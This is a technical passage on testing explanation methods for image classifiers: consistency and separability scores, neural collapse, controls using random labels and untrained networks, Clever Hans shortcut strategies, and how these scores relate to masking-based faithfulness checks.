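Pixel similarity misses some kinds of likeness. Two pictures of the same striped fabric have quite different pixels if the stripes shift slightly, so the comparison is worth repeating with the raw activations of an early layer. Deng and colleagues' activation patterns are unsuitable for this because they come from the last convolutional layer and already reflect most of what the network has learned.

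Both controls can also remove too much. If a network recognises bananas by their yellow colour, matching pictures for colour removes part of its real decision logic from the comparison. A gap between classes that remains after matching is therefore good evidence that the gap isn't due only to similarity between the pictures, but the explanation may still be correct if the gap disappears.

### Neural collapse

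Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three designs of image network on seven standard data sets and continued long after the networks had classified practically all the training pictures correctly. They tracked the last-layer features, which are the numbers that the output layer receives. In a ResNet these are the pooled activations. Four things happened together as training went on:

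- The features of each class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, after subtraction of the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other.
- The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its centred average.
- The network's decision became equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest average.

They call this neural collapse. For $C$ classes, the cosine between any two centred averages approaches

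$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

or −0.11 for ten classes. Centring alone already gives averages of equal length this mean cosine, so no arrangement of them can have a lower confusability. For the same reason, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, warns that a mean cosine near $-1/(C-1)$ is no evidence of learning, and withdraws earlier claims that relied on it. The evidence for collapse is that all the angles are nearly equal.

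Collapse doesn't determine confusability when the features aren't centred. For example, if three classes collapse to (6, 5, 5), (5, 6, 5) and (5, 5, 6), the cosine between any two is 0.99 before centring and −0.5 after it, although consistency is 1 in both cases.

### A perfect score for any explanation

Suppose a method computes its explanation only from the last-layer features $h(x)$ and the class $y$, by some fixed rule $\varphi$. After complete collapse, every training picture of class $y$ has the same features, the class average $\mu_y$. Then

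$$E(x) = \varphi(h(x), y) = \varphi(\mu_y, y),$$

which no longer depends on the picture. All explanations within a class are identical, and as long as they aren't all zeros, their consistency is exactly 1.

$\varphi$ can be any deterministic rule, such as one that reports the ten least active channels or one that assigns each channel its neighbour's contribution. The neighbour rule is wrong about nearly every channel, but it also gives the same cosines between classes as the correct contributions, because it only reorders the entries. Only a method with a random component, such as sampling, would score below 1.

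When collapse is nearly complete, smooth rules still score close to 1. If all the features of a class lie within a distance $r$ of their average, and $\varphi$ magnifies differences by at most a factor of $L$, any two explanations in the class are at most $2Lr$ apart. Rules with a cut-off are less predictable, because a tiny change can alter which channels are in the top ten if the tenth and eleventh are almost tied.

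Decision patterns for ResNet and GoogLeNet are explanations of this kind. The activation patterns of these networks are the last-layer features, so the consistency of these patterns directly measures how far collapse has gone. Deng and colleagues report an activation-pattern consistency of 0.894 for ResNet on CIFAR-10, which means collapse was incomplete, but partial collapse may still account for some of the decision patterns' consistency of 0.973.

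The score is correct in that a collapsed network takes the same last step for every training picture of a class, but a last-layer explanation can't show whether the earlier computation was also the same. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns only to distinguish animals from objects. If its features collapse for every picture, frogs and horses end up at the same point, and a classifier that reads those features can name the ten original classes with at most 20% accuracy. An explanation built from those features also can't show that the network recognised frogs by one set of cues and horses by another.

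### Held-out pictures and earlier layers

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training pictures. Hui and colleagues measured it on held-out pictures as well, using the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean squared distance from a picture's features to its class average}}{\text{mean squared distance from a class average to the overall mean}}.$$

This ratio gives a rough estimate of consistency. After centring, the mean dot product of two members of a class is the squared length of the class average, which is typically the denominator of $\rho$. The squared length of a single picture's features is typically the denominator plus the numerator. The mean cosine within a class is therefore about $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.99 when $\rho$ is 0.01 and 0.5 when $\rho$ is 1.

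Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image collections until the training error was zero and the loss almost zero. The ratio on held-out pictures was always much larger than on training pictures and never became negligible. They also explain that held-out pictures can hardly collapse to the right points, because if this happened for training sets of every size, a network trained on only ten pictures would have to yield the best possible classifier.

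The two ratios can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures, the held-out ratio fell and the training ratio rose, at least at the point where they stopped training. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on the difference between the within-class variance of training pictures and that of all possible pictures. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pictures per class, so halving it takes four times as many pictures.

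Held-out pictures are therefore better for a consistency score, but they don't completely remove the problem. Hui and colleagues note that a network whose features vary widely within a class would make noisy decisions. An accurate network must limit that variation on new pictures too, so some consistency in the last layer follows from accuracy alone.

Consistency in the early part of a neuron path seems harder to attribute to collapse than consistency in the last layer. Hui and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. They call this experiment preliminary.

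### How far collapse goes in large models

Collapse is weaker on difficult tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original measurements the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. If these were ratios of total variance, like $\rho$, consistency would be above 0.999 for the digits and below 0.5 for the reduced ImageNet.

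Ordinary training may also stop before collapse occurs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked ResNet-50 on two image collections and the language model BERT on two text collections. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and the values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

Abrahao examined 14 language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, treating the next token (a word or part of a word) as the class. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models, and 69% in the other. By the conversion above, the features would have a centred consistency of only about 0.1 to 0.2 in those 13 models. The share hardly changed with model size. Abrahao argues that the model needs this variance to store context,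 so it isn't a sign of unfinished collapse. Abrahao proves that the features of a two-token category must keep some spread if the choice between the tokens depends on the context, and conjectures that the same holds for larger categories.

Some theory suggests the opposite. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) is about the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that within-class spread in a three-layer network is small whenever the loss and its gradient are small, and that the amount of spread depends on the size of both. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the trend towards collapse is visible well before collapse is complete. An evaluator can't assume either outcome and should report $\rho$ for the network and pictures in question.

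### Networks trained on random labels

A network can fit labels that have nothing to do with its inputs. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes the standard experiment, which gives every training picture a class drawn at random. Deep networks still reach zero training error, but they fail to predict the classes of new pictures, whether those classes are the true ones or are also drawn at random.

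Such a network may also collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) studies a common mathematical model of collapse that treats the last-layer features as free variables, as if the network could give any picture any features. The model does not include the pictures themselves, so it predicts the same collapse for random labels as for true ones. Real networks are less flexible, and *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that memorising wrongly labelled examples makes their collapse less complete.

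To the extent that collapse occurs, last-layer explanations will be highly consistent across a "class" of unrelated pictures. A training picture of a truck and one of a frog, both randomly labelled "cat", would have nearly the same explanation because the network has memorised both. The explanation would correctly describe the network's last step, but its consistency would not be evidence that the network had learned a general rule for recognising the class.

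This seems to conflict with Li and Zhang's finding that their consistency scores fell as they randomised more labels. But they compute interactions by masking parts of the input, and the network hasn't memorised the masked inputs. Their explanations therefore depend on how the network behaves away from the training examples, and collapse doesn't guarantee anything about that behaviour.

An evaluator can check for memorisation directly by using held-out pictures. If the evaluator gives these random labels too, and the explanation method doesn't use the labels, explanations of pictures with the same label will on average be no more alike than explanations of pictures with different labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks with different starting weights that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs.

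The randomisation has to allow a picture to keep its correct label by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that otherwise the picture would carry information about its label. With only two classes, every cat would be labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", and the network could learn the task as easily as before.

### Controls for the class tests

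Each control removes one possible cause of the original score, or keeps only that cause, and compares the new score with the original. If the two scores are similar, that cause could still explain the result.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pictures from different classes | Likeness in pixels produced the gap between classes | Likeness that pixels don't capture, and collapse |
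| Early-layer activations | Simple features such as colours and edges separate the classes equally well | Collapse in later layers |
| Untrained or weight-randomised network | The pictures and the network's design produce the score without any learning | Memorisation and collapse |
| Random labels, training pictures | Fitting arbitrary labels is enough to produce the score | Likeness between pictures of a true class |
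| Held-out pictures | The score depends on having memorised those pictures | Likeness between pictures, and consistency that accuracy requires |

The untrained network has been used as a control the longest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's heatmap for a picture with its heatmap for the same picture after they replaced learned weights with random ones. They replaced all the weights at once, successive layers cumulatively, or a single layer. A method whose heatmaps hardly change can't reveal what the network has learned. In a related test, they compared heatmaps from networks trained on true labels and on random labels.

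Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two ways of sharpening heatmaps, did badly. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes such failures to the explanations' alignment with the input. Because the explanations partly reproduce the input images, their consistency would largely measure how similar those images are.

Two later papers dispute how much the test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised. An untrained network is still useful as a control despite these objections, but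 an evaluator should report the randomisation method and include pictures in which the explanation could highlight more than one object.

Passing Adebayo and colleagues' test also doesn't show that the class scores depend on learning. In an untrained network that gives nearly equal activations for every picture, new random output weights change every decision pattern almost completely, so the method passes. But when each explanation targets the picture's true class, that class's output weights alone still produce high consistency and low confusability. The evaluator therefore needs to recompute both scores on the untrained network as well, preferably with a fixed target class.

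### Plausible explanations of random networks

Recent studies found that other popular tests also give good results for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. A second language model described 100 patterns from each autoencoder, then tried to recognise from the descriptions where the patterns were active.

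The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially large ones. This is because a random network can still produce a recognisable pattern for the word "trainers", which enters the network as the same numbers every time. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the scores fell to about the level of guessing. Another measure did distinguish the models. Patterns in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few.

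*SAEBench* (2025) also shows that the choice of score matters. A trained model clearly outscored a random one on most measures that use known concepts, such as predicting a concept from a few patterns, but only slightly on automated descriptions. The random model scored higher on one measure of how selectively a pattern affects a concept. *SAEBench* cautions that its measures were meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model.

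Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explanation method instead of the model. They held parts of the autoencoder at or close to random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In artificial data with known patterns of varying frequency, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, although they accounted for 71% of the variance. Randomising the explanation method is a useful extra control for the class tests, because it can show that a trained network produces good scores even when the method contributes little.

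*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper proposes a general test that repeats the whole analysis on many randomised networks and counts how often they do at least as well as the trained one. It calculates the p-value as in a permutation test, so 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.048 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

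The paper applied the test to simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, with 100 random networks in each experiment:

| Information | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT, 500 sentences | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
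| Location of a named place | Pythia with 160 million parameters | The final layers were better by about 25 standard deviations |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept the learned word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% was still recoverable after the last random layer. A comparison with guessing would have attributed all of this to the later layers. According to the paper, a layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Failing means only that the trained layers don't make the information significantly easier to read than random layers do.

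None of these experiments measured consistency or separability in an image classifier, but the procedure applies directly to one. The evaluator should compare the gap between within-class and between-class similarity, because consistency alone is close to 1 in any random network that gives nearly the same output for every picture.

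## Correct explanations that fail the tests

The controls above detect undeserved good scores, but poor scores can be misleading too. The tests assume that a model treats inputs of one class alike and different classes differently. If either assumption is false, a correct explanation gets a poor score.

### Horses recognised by shape or by a tag

Suppose a classifier usually recognises horses by their shape, but has also learned that one photographer, who took many of the horse pictures, prints a name tag in the corner. Of ten horse pictures, it recognises eight by shape and two by the tag, each with a horse score of 5. Two methods split this score between a shape channel and a tag channel:

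| Method | Eight pictures recognised by shape | Two pictures recognised by the tag | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 0.64 |
| Merging | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 |

The correct method produces two clusters at right angles. Of the 45 pairs of pictures, 16 have one member in each cluster and a cosine of 0, which lowers consistency to 29/45.

The merging method reports the class average for every horse. Its explanations are perfectly consistent and their contributions add up to the score of 5, but they are wrong for all ten pictures. They imply that covering the tag would lower every score from 5 to 4, but eight scores would stay at 5 and two would fall to 0.

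### Finding strategies by clustering explanations

A real classifier behaved much like this. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an older type of image model trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, which no one had noticed. They computed a heatmap for every horse picture by relevance propagation, linked each heatmap to similar ones, and looked for groups with few links between them. They found four:

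- a horse and its rider,
- a source tag in portrait-format pictures,
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding,
- a source tag in landscape-format pictures.

Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task. The two tag groups probably represent one strategy, since the tag's position depends on the picture's format. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on how one compares the explanations.

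Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, replaced heatmaps with the relevance of each unit in a layer, which doesn't depend on position. They describe the explanations $\nu$ of class $k$ as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda^k_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu^k_i, \Sigma^k_i)$$

Here $\lambda^k_i$ is the share of cluster $i$, $\mu^k_i$ its centre and $\Sigma^k_i$ its spread. Each centre is a prototype, or typical way of reaching the class. In ImageNet's "carton" class, they found a group of cartons with cats inside, for which the network used cat features to raise the carton score. This group got its own prototype once they allowed enough prototypes. Other prototypes exposed labelling errors, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat". A network that treats the tigers differently from house cats is arguably right, but its explanations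 for the class will be less consistent.

Their evaluation also shows that one kind of consistency can mean little. They fitted prototypes to different subsets of the data and measured how similar the resulting prototypes were. They also fitted one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and measured how often held-out pictures were assigned to the right prototype. Guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

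| Representation | Similarity across subsets, three networks | Correct assignment, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevances | 91.7%, 90.6%, 96.1% | 56.4%, 66.5%, 71.3% |
| Strongest activations | 99.3%, 99.2%, 99.1% | 27.5%, 39.5%, 36.1% |

The activations gave more stable prototypes than the relevances but separated the animals much less well. Relevances describe the score of a particular class, so the label may account for part of their lead in the last column.

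Clustering can also miss some of a network's strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues on known cues. When half of the handwritten zeros in a data set were red, the explanations formed two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. Results were worse on harder data sets, most of which contained groups of only eight training pictures. For four of nine data sets, the clusters were too poor to use, including both in which hair colour was linked to gender. Some of the others needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that anyone who didn't know the cue would have found the same clusters. Failing to find several clusters is therefore weak evidence that the network has only one strategy.

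A network can also have a single strategy because it relies entirely on a shortcut. In one of these data sets, the task was to tell dark squares from bright ones, but the brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the training pictures. On test pictures without this link, the network was right only 51.1% of the time, and only 1.8% of the time in the worst of the four groups. It evidently judged almost every picture by the background, so a correct explanation of this network should be highly consistent.

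### Clusters of neuron paths

Xie and colleagues expected some variety within classes, for instance between yellow and brown cats. They therefore ran k-means on the neuron paths of each class and compared the Jaccard similarities with and without clusters:

| Network and data | Clusters per class | Same class | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
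| Five-layer network, MNIST | 4 | 0.628 | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.486 | 0.524 | 0.260 | 0.232 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 4 | 0.478 | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.300 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 4 | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.331 | 0.322 |

On MNIST, the paths for two pictures of the same digit from different clusters are no more alike than the paths for pictures of different digits. One cluster of 4s contains examples that look like 9s. If these results are right, the first premise fails badly for some pairs of pictures. But on ImageNet, clustering didn't raise the similarity.

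K-means groups similar paths together, so it pushes the two cluster columns apart whether or not there are real groups. For example, explanations spread evenly over all angles from 0° to 90° have a mean cosine of 0.81. Cutting the range at 45° gives two "clusters" with a mean cosine of 0.95 within them and 0.67 between them.

The clusters also seem to be very unequal in size. If the MNIST averages all come from the same pictures, then 0.628 is a weighted average of 0.708 for pairs within a cluster and 0.381 for pairs in different clusters, and about three quarters of all pairs must lie within a cluster. Four equal clusters would contain only a quarter of the pairs, so one cluster would need to hold about 87% of the class. The classifier would then use one main strategy for most pictures of a digit and different strategies for a few small groups. For ImageNet, 0.549 is higher than both 0.546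 and 0.331, so it can't be a weighted average of them, and those averages must come from different pictures or weight them differently.

A held-out check that clusters half of a class's pictures and assigns the other half to the nearest cluster would not solve the problem by itself, because this assignment also sorts pictures by similarity. The evenly spread explanations would again score 0.95 and 0.67. A better check is whether the clusters predict something that played no part in forming them, such as whether a new horse picture contains the tag. One can also fit mixtures with one, two or more clusters to the first half and see which makes the second half most probable. If one cluster does as well as four, there is little reason to speak of four strategies.

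### When the class average describes no decision

Suppose the classifier recognises half of the horses by shape and half by the tag. The average of (5, 0) and (0, 5) is (2.5, 2.5), an explanation that fits none of the pictures. Every horse then has a decision pattern shift of 0.29 by the measure that Deng and colleagues use, although every decision is routine. Only a picture that the network recognised equally by shape and by tag would have a shift of zero, and there are no such pictures. With the original split of eight pictures recognised by shape and two by the tag, the shifts are 0.03 for shape and 0.76 for the tag, so the two tag pictures look like failures even if the network classifies them correctly and confidently.

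Lapuschkin and colleagues give a similar example with ships. A network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or bow, but the average heatmap highlighted only the middle of the picture. All three features are sensible evidence for a ship, so using several strategies isn't necessarily a flaw.

Deng and colleagues trained VGG16 on handwritten digits whose colour strongly predicted the digit, then tested it on digits with unrelated colours, where a strategy based on colour no longer fits. The shifts from the class average had a peak near zero and several others further out. They attribute this to the network having learned a separate decision pattern for each colour, so that a test digit's colour determined which pattern it triggered. The peak near zero presumably contains digits that happened to have their usual colour.

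This is plausible, but the distribution combines all ten digits, so the peaks could also appear if some digits had larger shifts than others. Sorting the shifts by digit and colour would distinguish the two explanations. There may also be more strategies than peaks, because two quite different patterns can be equally far from the average.

Measuring the distance to the nearest of several prototypes avoids averaging over strategies. Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes made pictures from other classes easier to detect but made the prototypes less stable. Another drawback is that once cats in cartons have their own prototype, a carton decision based on cat features no longer looks unusual.

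### Classes that share their logic

The second premise fails when classes have a lot in common. Dreyer and colleagues computed one VGG16 prototype for each of the first 20 ImageNet classes and compared the prototypes by cosine similarity. The fish and the birds formed separate groups. The prototypes for the robin and the brambling, two birds with orange-brown plumage, had a similarity of 80%. A grey-and-white spotted texture indicated the brambling, and a particular combination of brown, white and black patches indicated the robin.

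Suppose three channels respond to orange plumage, the robin's patches and the brambling's spots, with these contributions:

| Picture | Orange plumage | Patches | Spots | Score for its own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Brambling | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The cosine is 36/45, or 0.8. The shared channel supplies two thirds of each score but doesn't help decide between the two birds, because it raises both scores equally. A method that left it out would report (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are perfectly separable. These explanations would show why the network output "robin" rather than "brambling", but not why it output "robin" rather than "goldfish". Rewarding maximum separation therefore favours methods that omit what classes share.

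### Comparing explanations with the model's confusions

The model's own mistakes offer a better standard than maximum separation. If a network often takes robins for bramblings, robin pictures must contain much of what it counts as evidence for a brambling, and the explanations of the two classes should usually be similar. If it never confuses robins with lorries, there is less reason to expect similarity. One can check this as follows:

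1. For every pair of classes, compute the similarity of their average explanations, using only correctly classified pictures and a target that doesn't reveal the label.
2. On other pictures, count how often the network mistakes either class for the other.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.
4. Run a permutation test that shuffles the class names in one list.

The test has to shuffle whole classes because pairs of classes, like pairs of pictures, aren't independent.

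An accurate network makes too few mistakes to fill such a table. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) therefore train a simple linear classifier on each hidden layer to reproduce the network's predictions, and record which classes it confuses. They then build a graph that links two classes more strongly the more often one is mistaken for the other. On CIFAR-100, groups of related classes such as animals or trees emerged during training. The graphs also revealed less obvious links, such as one between flatfish and men, and showed that the network used seasonal colours to tell tree species apart.

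These graphs measure confusion between classes, and a similarity matrix like that of Dreyer and colleagues could measure how similar the classes' explanations are. Computing both for the same network would be a fairly simple experiment. It should include the activation patterns as a baseline, because confusion and explanations both depend on the activations and will correlate to some extent for that reason alone.

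Even a correct explanation shouldn't match the network's confusions perfectly. The network may confuse flatfish with men because anglers pose with their catch. Such pictures contain evidence for both classes, and the network could recognise each by entirely different features. The robin and the brambling share most of their evidence, but the network will rarely confuse them if the spots reliably distinguish them. Pairs that depart from the general trend are worth inspecting individually.

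### Several strategies or a noisy method

A consistency of 0.64 can mean that the network has two strategies, or that the explanation method is unreliable. For methods that involve random sampling, repeated runs help to separate these. Let $w$ be the mean cosine between different pictures of a class and $r$ the mean cosine between two runs on the same picture. If each run adds independent noise of similar strength, the noise lowers both numbers by about the same factor, and the consistency without noise is roughly

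$$\frac{w}{r}.$$

With $w = 0.64$ and $r = 0.65$, the result is 0.98, so noise accounts for nearly all of the inconsistency. With $r = 0.98$, the result is 0.65, and the pictures really do have different explanations. Relevance propagation and decision patterns give the same explanation every time, so their $r$ is 1 and doesn't measure noise. For these methods, one can instead explain slightly altered copies of a picture, such as copies shifted by one pixel, provided the network's scores hardly change.

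Repeated runs also improve the held-out check. If the first run assigns a picture to a cluster and the second supplies the explanation used in the comparison, clusters caused by random noise will disappear, though a stable error in the method would remain.

Another approach is to merge two known classes and check whether the explanations reveal the split. In *Class Introspection*, Kage and Andreadis (2021) gave handwritten 1s and 8s the same label, trained a network on the merged class, and clustered its SHAP explanations. The merged class split into two clusters, while the other classes each formed one main cluster. Clustering the raw pixels separated 0s from 1s but not 1s from 8s, so the explanations seem to capture more than the visual difference between the digits. The result depended on careful tuning of the clustering. A method that finds no split isn't necessarily wrong, because a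 network can assign to the merged class whatever doesn't fit the others.

Masking each cluster's features tests the strategies most directly. For the horses, the correct explanation predicts a crossed pattern:

| Pictures | Tag masked | Horse masked |
|---|---|---|
| Tag cluster | Score falls | Score hardly changes |
| Shape cluster | Score hardly changes | Score falls |

If the clusters came from noise, both would respond to each mask in much the same way.

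Xie and colleagues ran part of this test. For each cluster, they merged the neurons that appeared in most of its paths, masked them in every picture of the cluster, and counted how many predictions changed. On MNIST, with merged paths containing 14.6% of the neurons, masking the paths for four clusters per class changed 94.1% of predictions, compared with 89.2% for a single path per class. Masking all the other neurons instead changed 3.9% and 8.4%, respectively. The cluster paths thus captured the important neurons somewhat better, which supports the idea of separate strategies, but the difference is small. Using seven or ten clusters at the same width did not clearly improve the results further. A stricter test would mask one cluster's path in the pictures of another cluster of the same class. If the two clusters represent separate strategies, this should change far fewer predictions than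 masking each cluster's own path.

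## How the tests relate to faithfulness checks

Masking a name tag to see whether a "horse" score falls tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model used. Consistency and separability don't test this. Nobody can directly observe which parts a network used for a decision, so researchers instead check whether the parts' contributions add up to the output and whether changing the parts changes the output as the explanation predicts.

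### Adding up and predicting changes

Let $c_k$ be the contribution that an explanation assigns to part $k$, and $g(x)$ the class score of input $x$. The sum check requires

$$\sum_k c_k = g(x).$$

The masking check sets some parts $T$ to zero or another baseline value. It then compares the actual drop in the score with the drop that the explanation implies:

$$g(x) - g(x \text{ with } T \text{ masked}) \approx \sum_{k \in T} c_k.$$

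Cat A's score of 5 comes from three channels, whose contributions the output layer adds together. Three possible splits of that score lead to different predictions about masking:

| Split | Sum | Score without channel 1 | Score without channel 2 | Score without channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Actual network | | 1 | 4 | 5 |

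All three splits pass the sum check, but only (4, 1, 0) predicts all three masking results. Deng and colleagues test decision patterns with a sum check. For ResNet and GoogLeNet, the patterns would also pass the masking check, because the output layer simply adds the channels.

If a network does more than add, there may be no way to split the score among features that passes for every mask. Suppose a network gives a cat score of 5 if it detects ears, whiskers or both, and 0 otherwise. In a picture with both, masking only one doesn't change the score, so each should contribute 0. Masking both lowers the score by 5, so their contributions should add up to 5. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and a masking result applies only to the masks tested.

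Neuron paths and circuits are sets, with no contributions to add up. For a set $S$, one can measure how much of the network's behaviour survives when only $S$ is left, and how much survives when $S$ is gone. If $m(S)$ is the score with everything outside $S$ masked, the two ratios are

$$K(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad R(S) = \frac{m(\text{all} \setminus S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

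*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this pair for circuits, under the names faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit has $K = 1$ and $R = 0$. When a network only adds its parts, the two ratios always sum to 1, so measuring one is enough. In the network where either ears or whiskers is enough, the set {ears} has $K = 1$ and $R = 1$ because ears are sufficient but not necessary. If the network needed both features, {ears} would have $K = 0$ and $R = 0$.

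### What an explanation contains and what the network used

Consistency and separability are properties of a collection of explanations. Good scores show that a reader could identify the class from the explanations, but a method that merely repeats the prediction as its explanation also scores well.

Research on probing makes the same distinction between information that a layer contains and information that the network uses. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Suppose a channel is active exactly when a photograph was taken at night, but has a weight of zero for every class. A probe could use this channel to identify night photographs perfectly, yet masking the channel would not change any class score. Only an intervention such as masking can show whether the network uses the information.

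### Masking critical decision paths

Xie and colleagues compared neuron paths within and between classes, and also ran faithfulness checks on the same paths. They masked each training picture's path by setting all its neurons to zero, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They then restored the path and masked everything else. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.8$, the path contained 13.3% of the neurons. Masking it changed 100% of the predictions, while masking the other 86.7% of the neurons changed 1.5%. They found similar trends on test pictures.

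The 1.5% is more impressive because the network kept nearly all its predictions with most of its neurons switched off. The 100% is harder to interpret without knowing the effect of masking a random 13.3% of neurons. A network guessing among ten equally common classes would still repeat a tenth of its predictions, so masking the path must push predictions away from the original class. This is plausible because masking the path removes neurons that support that class and leaves the evidence against it in place.

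The digit network's results fit this reading. Masking the whole path changed 95.8% of predictions, but masking only its most relevant fifth changed even more, 99.1%. Perhaps masking the whole path leaves little to favour any class, so some pictures end up in their original class by default.

Masking one fifth of the path at a time also revealed a large difference between two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Part of the path masked | VGG16, predictions changed | Twelve-layer network, predictions changed |
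|---|---|---|
| Most relevant fifth | 97.94% | 9.13% |
| Second fifth | 84.13% | 7.65% |
| Third fifth | 62.42% | 3.29% |
| Fourth fifth | 43.21% | 2.39% |
| Least relevant fifth | 22.64% | 0.58% |
| Whole path | 100% | 100% |

In both networks the effect falls steadily as relevance falls, which is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful. In the twelve-layer network, though, the five separate effects add up to only 23%. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on its paths are important. The figures also suggest redundancy, because for at least 77% of the pictures the network could do without any one fifth of these neurons.

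### Wide paths and shared neurons

Masking results depend on the width of the path, and so do the class tests. In this table the similarity gap is the similarity of paths within classes minus that between classes, in percentage points:

| Network and data | α | Width | Changed by masking the path | Changed by masking the rest | Similarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, SVHN | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 17.8 |
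| AlexNet, SVHN | 0.9 | 38.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 17.1 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 1 | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 2.9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 22.7 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% | 15.1 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2.0 |

A wide path includes nearly all the neurons that matter, but wide paths are harder to tell apart. A path containing every neuron would get perfect masking results without explaining anything. For AlexNet, $\alpha = 0.9$ is a good compromise. None of the tested values is a good compromise for the ImageNet network, because until the path includes almost every neuron, masking the neurons outside it changes more than 12% of predictions.

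Requiring consistency can also make an explanation less faithful. The merged paths that Xie and colleagues masked in whole groups of pictures show this. With one group per class, a merged path contains the neurons that appear in more than a chosen share of the class's paths. For AlexNet, the results were:

| Share of the class's paths that must contain the neuron | Width | Changed by masking the shared neurons | Changed by masking the rest |
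|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.3% | 99.4% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 13.6% | 99.1% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 96.3% | 16.3% |
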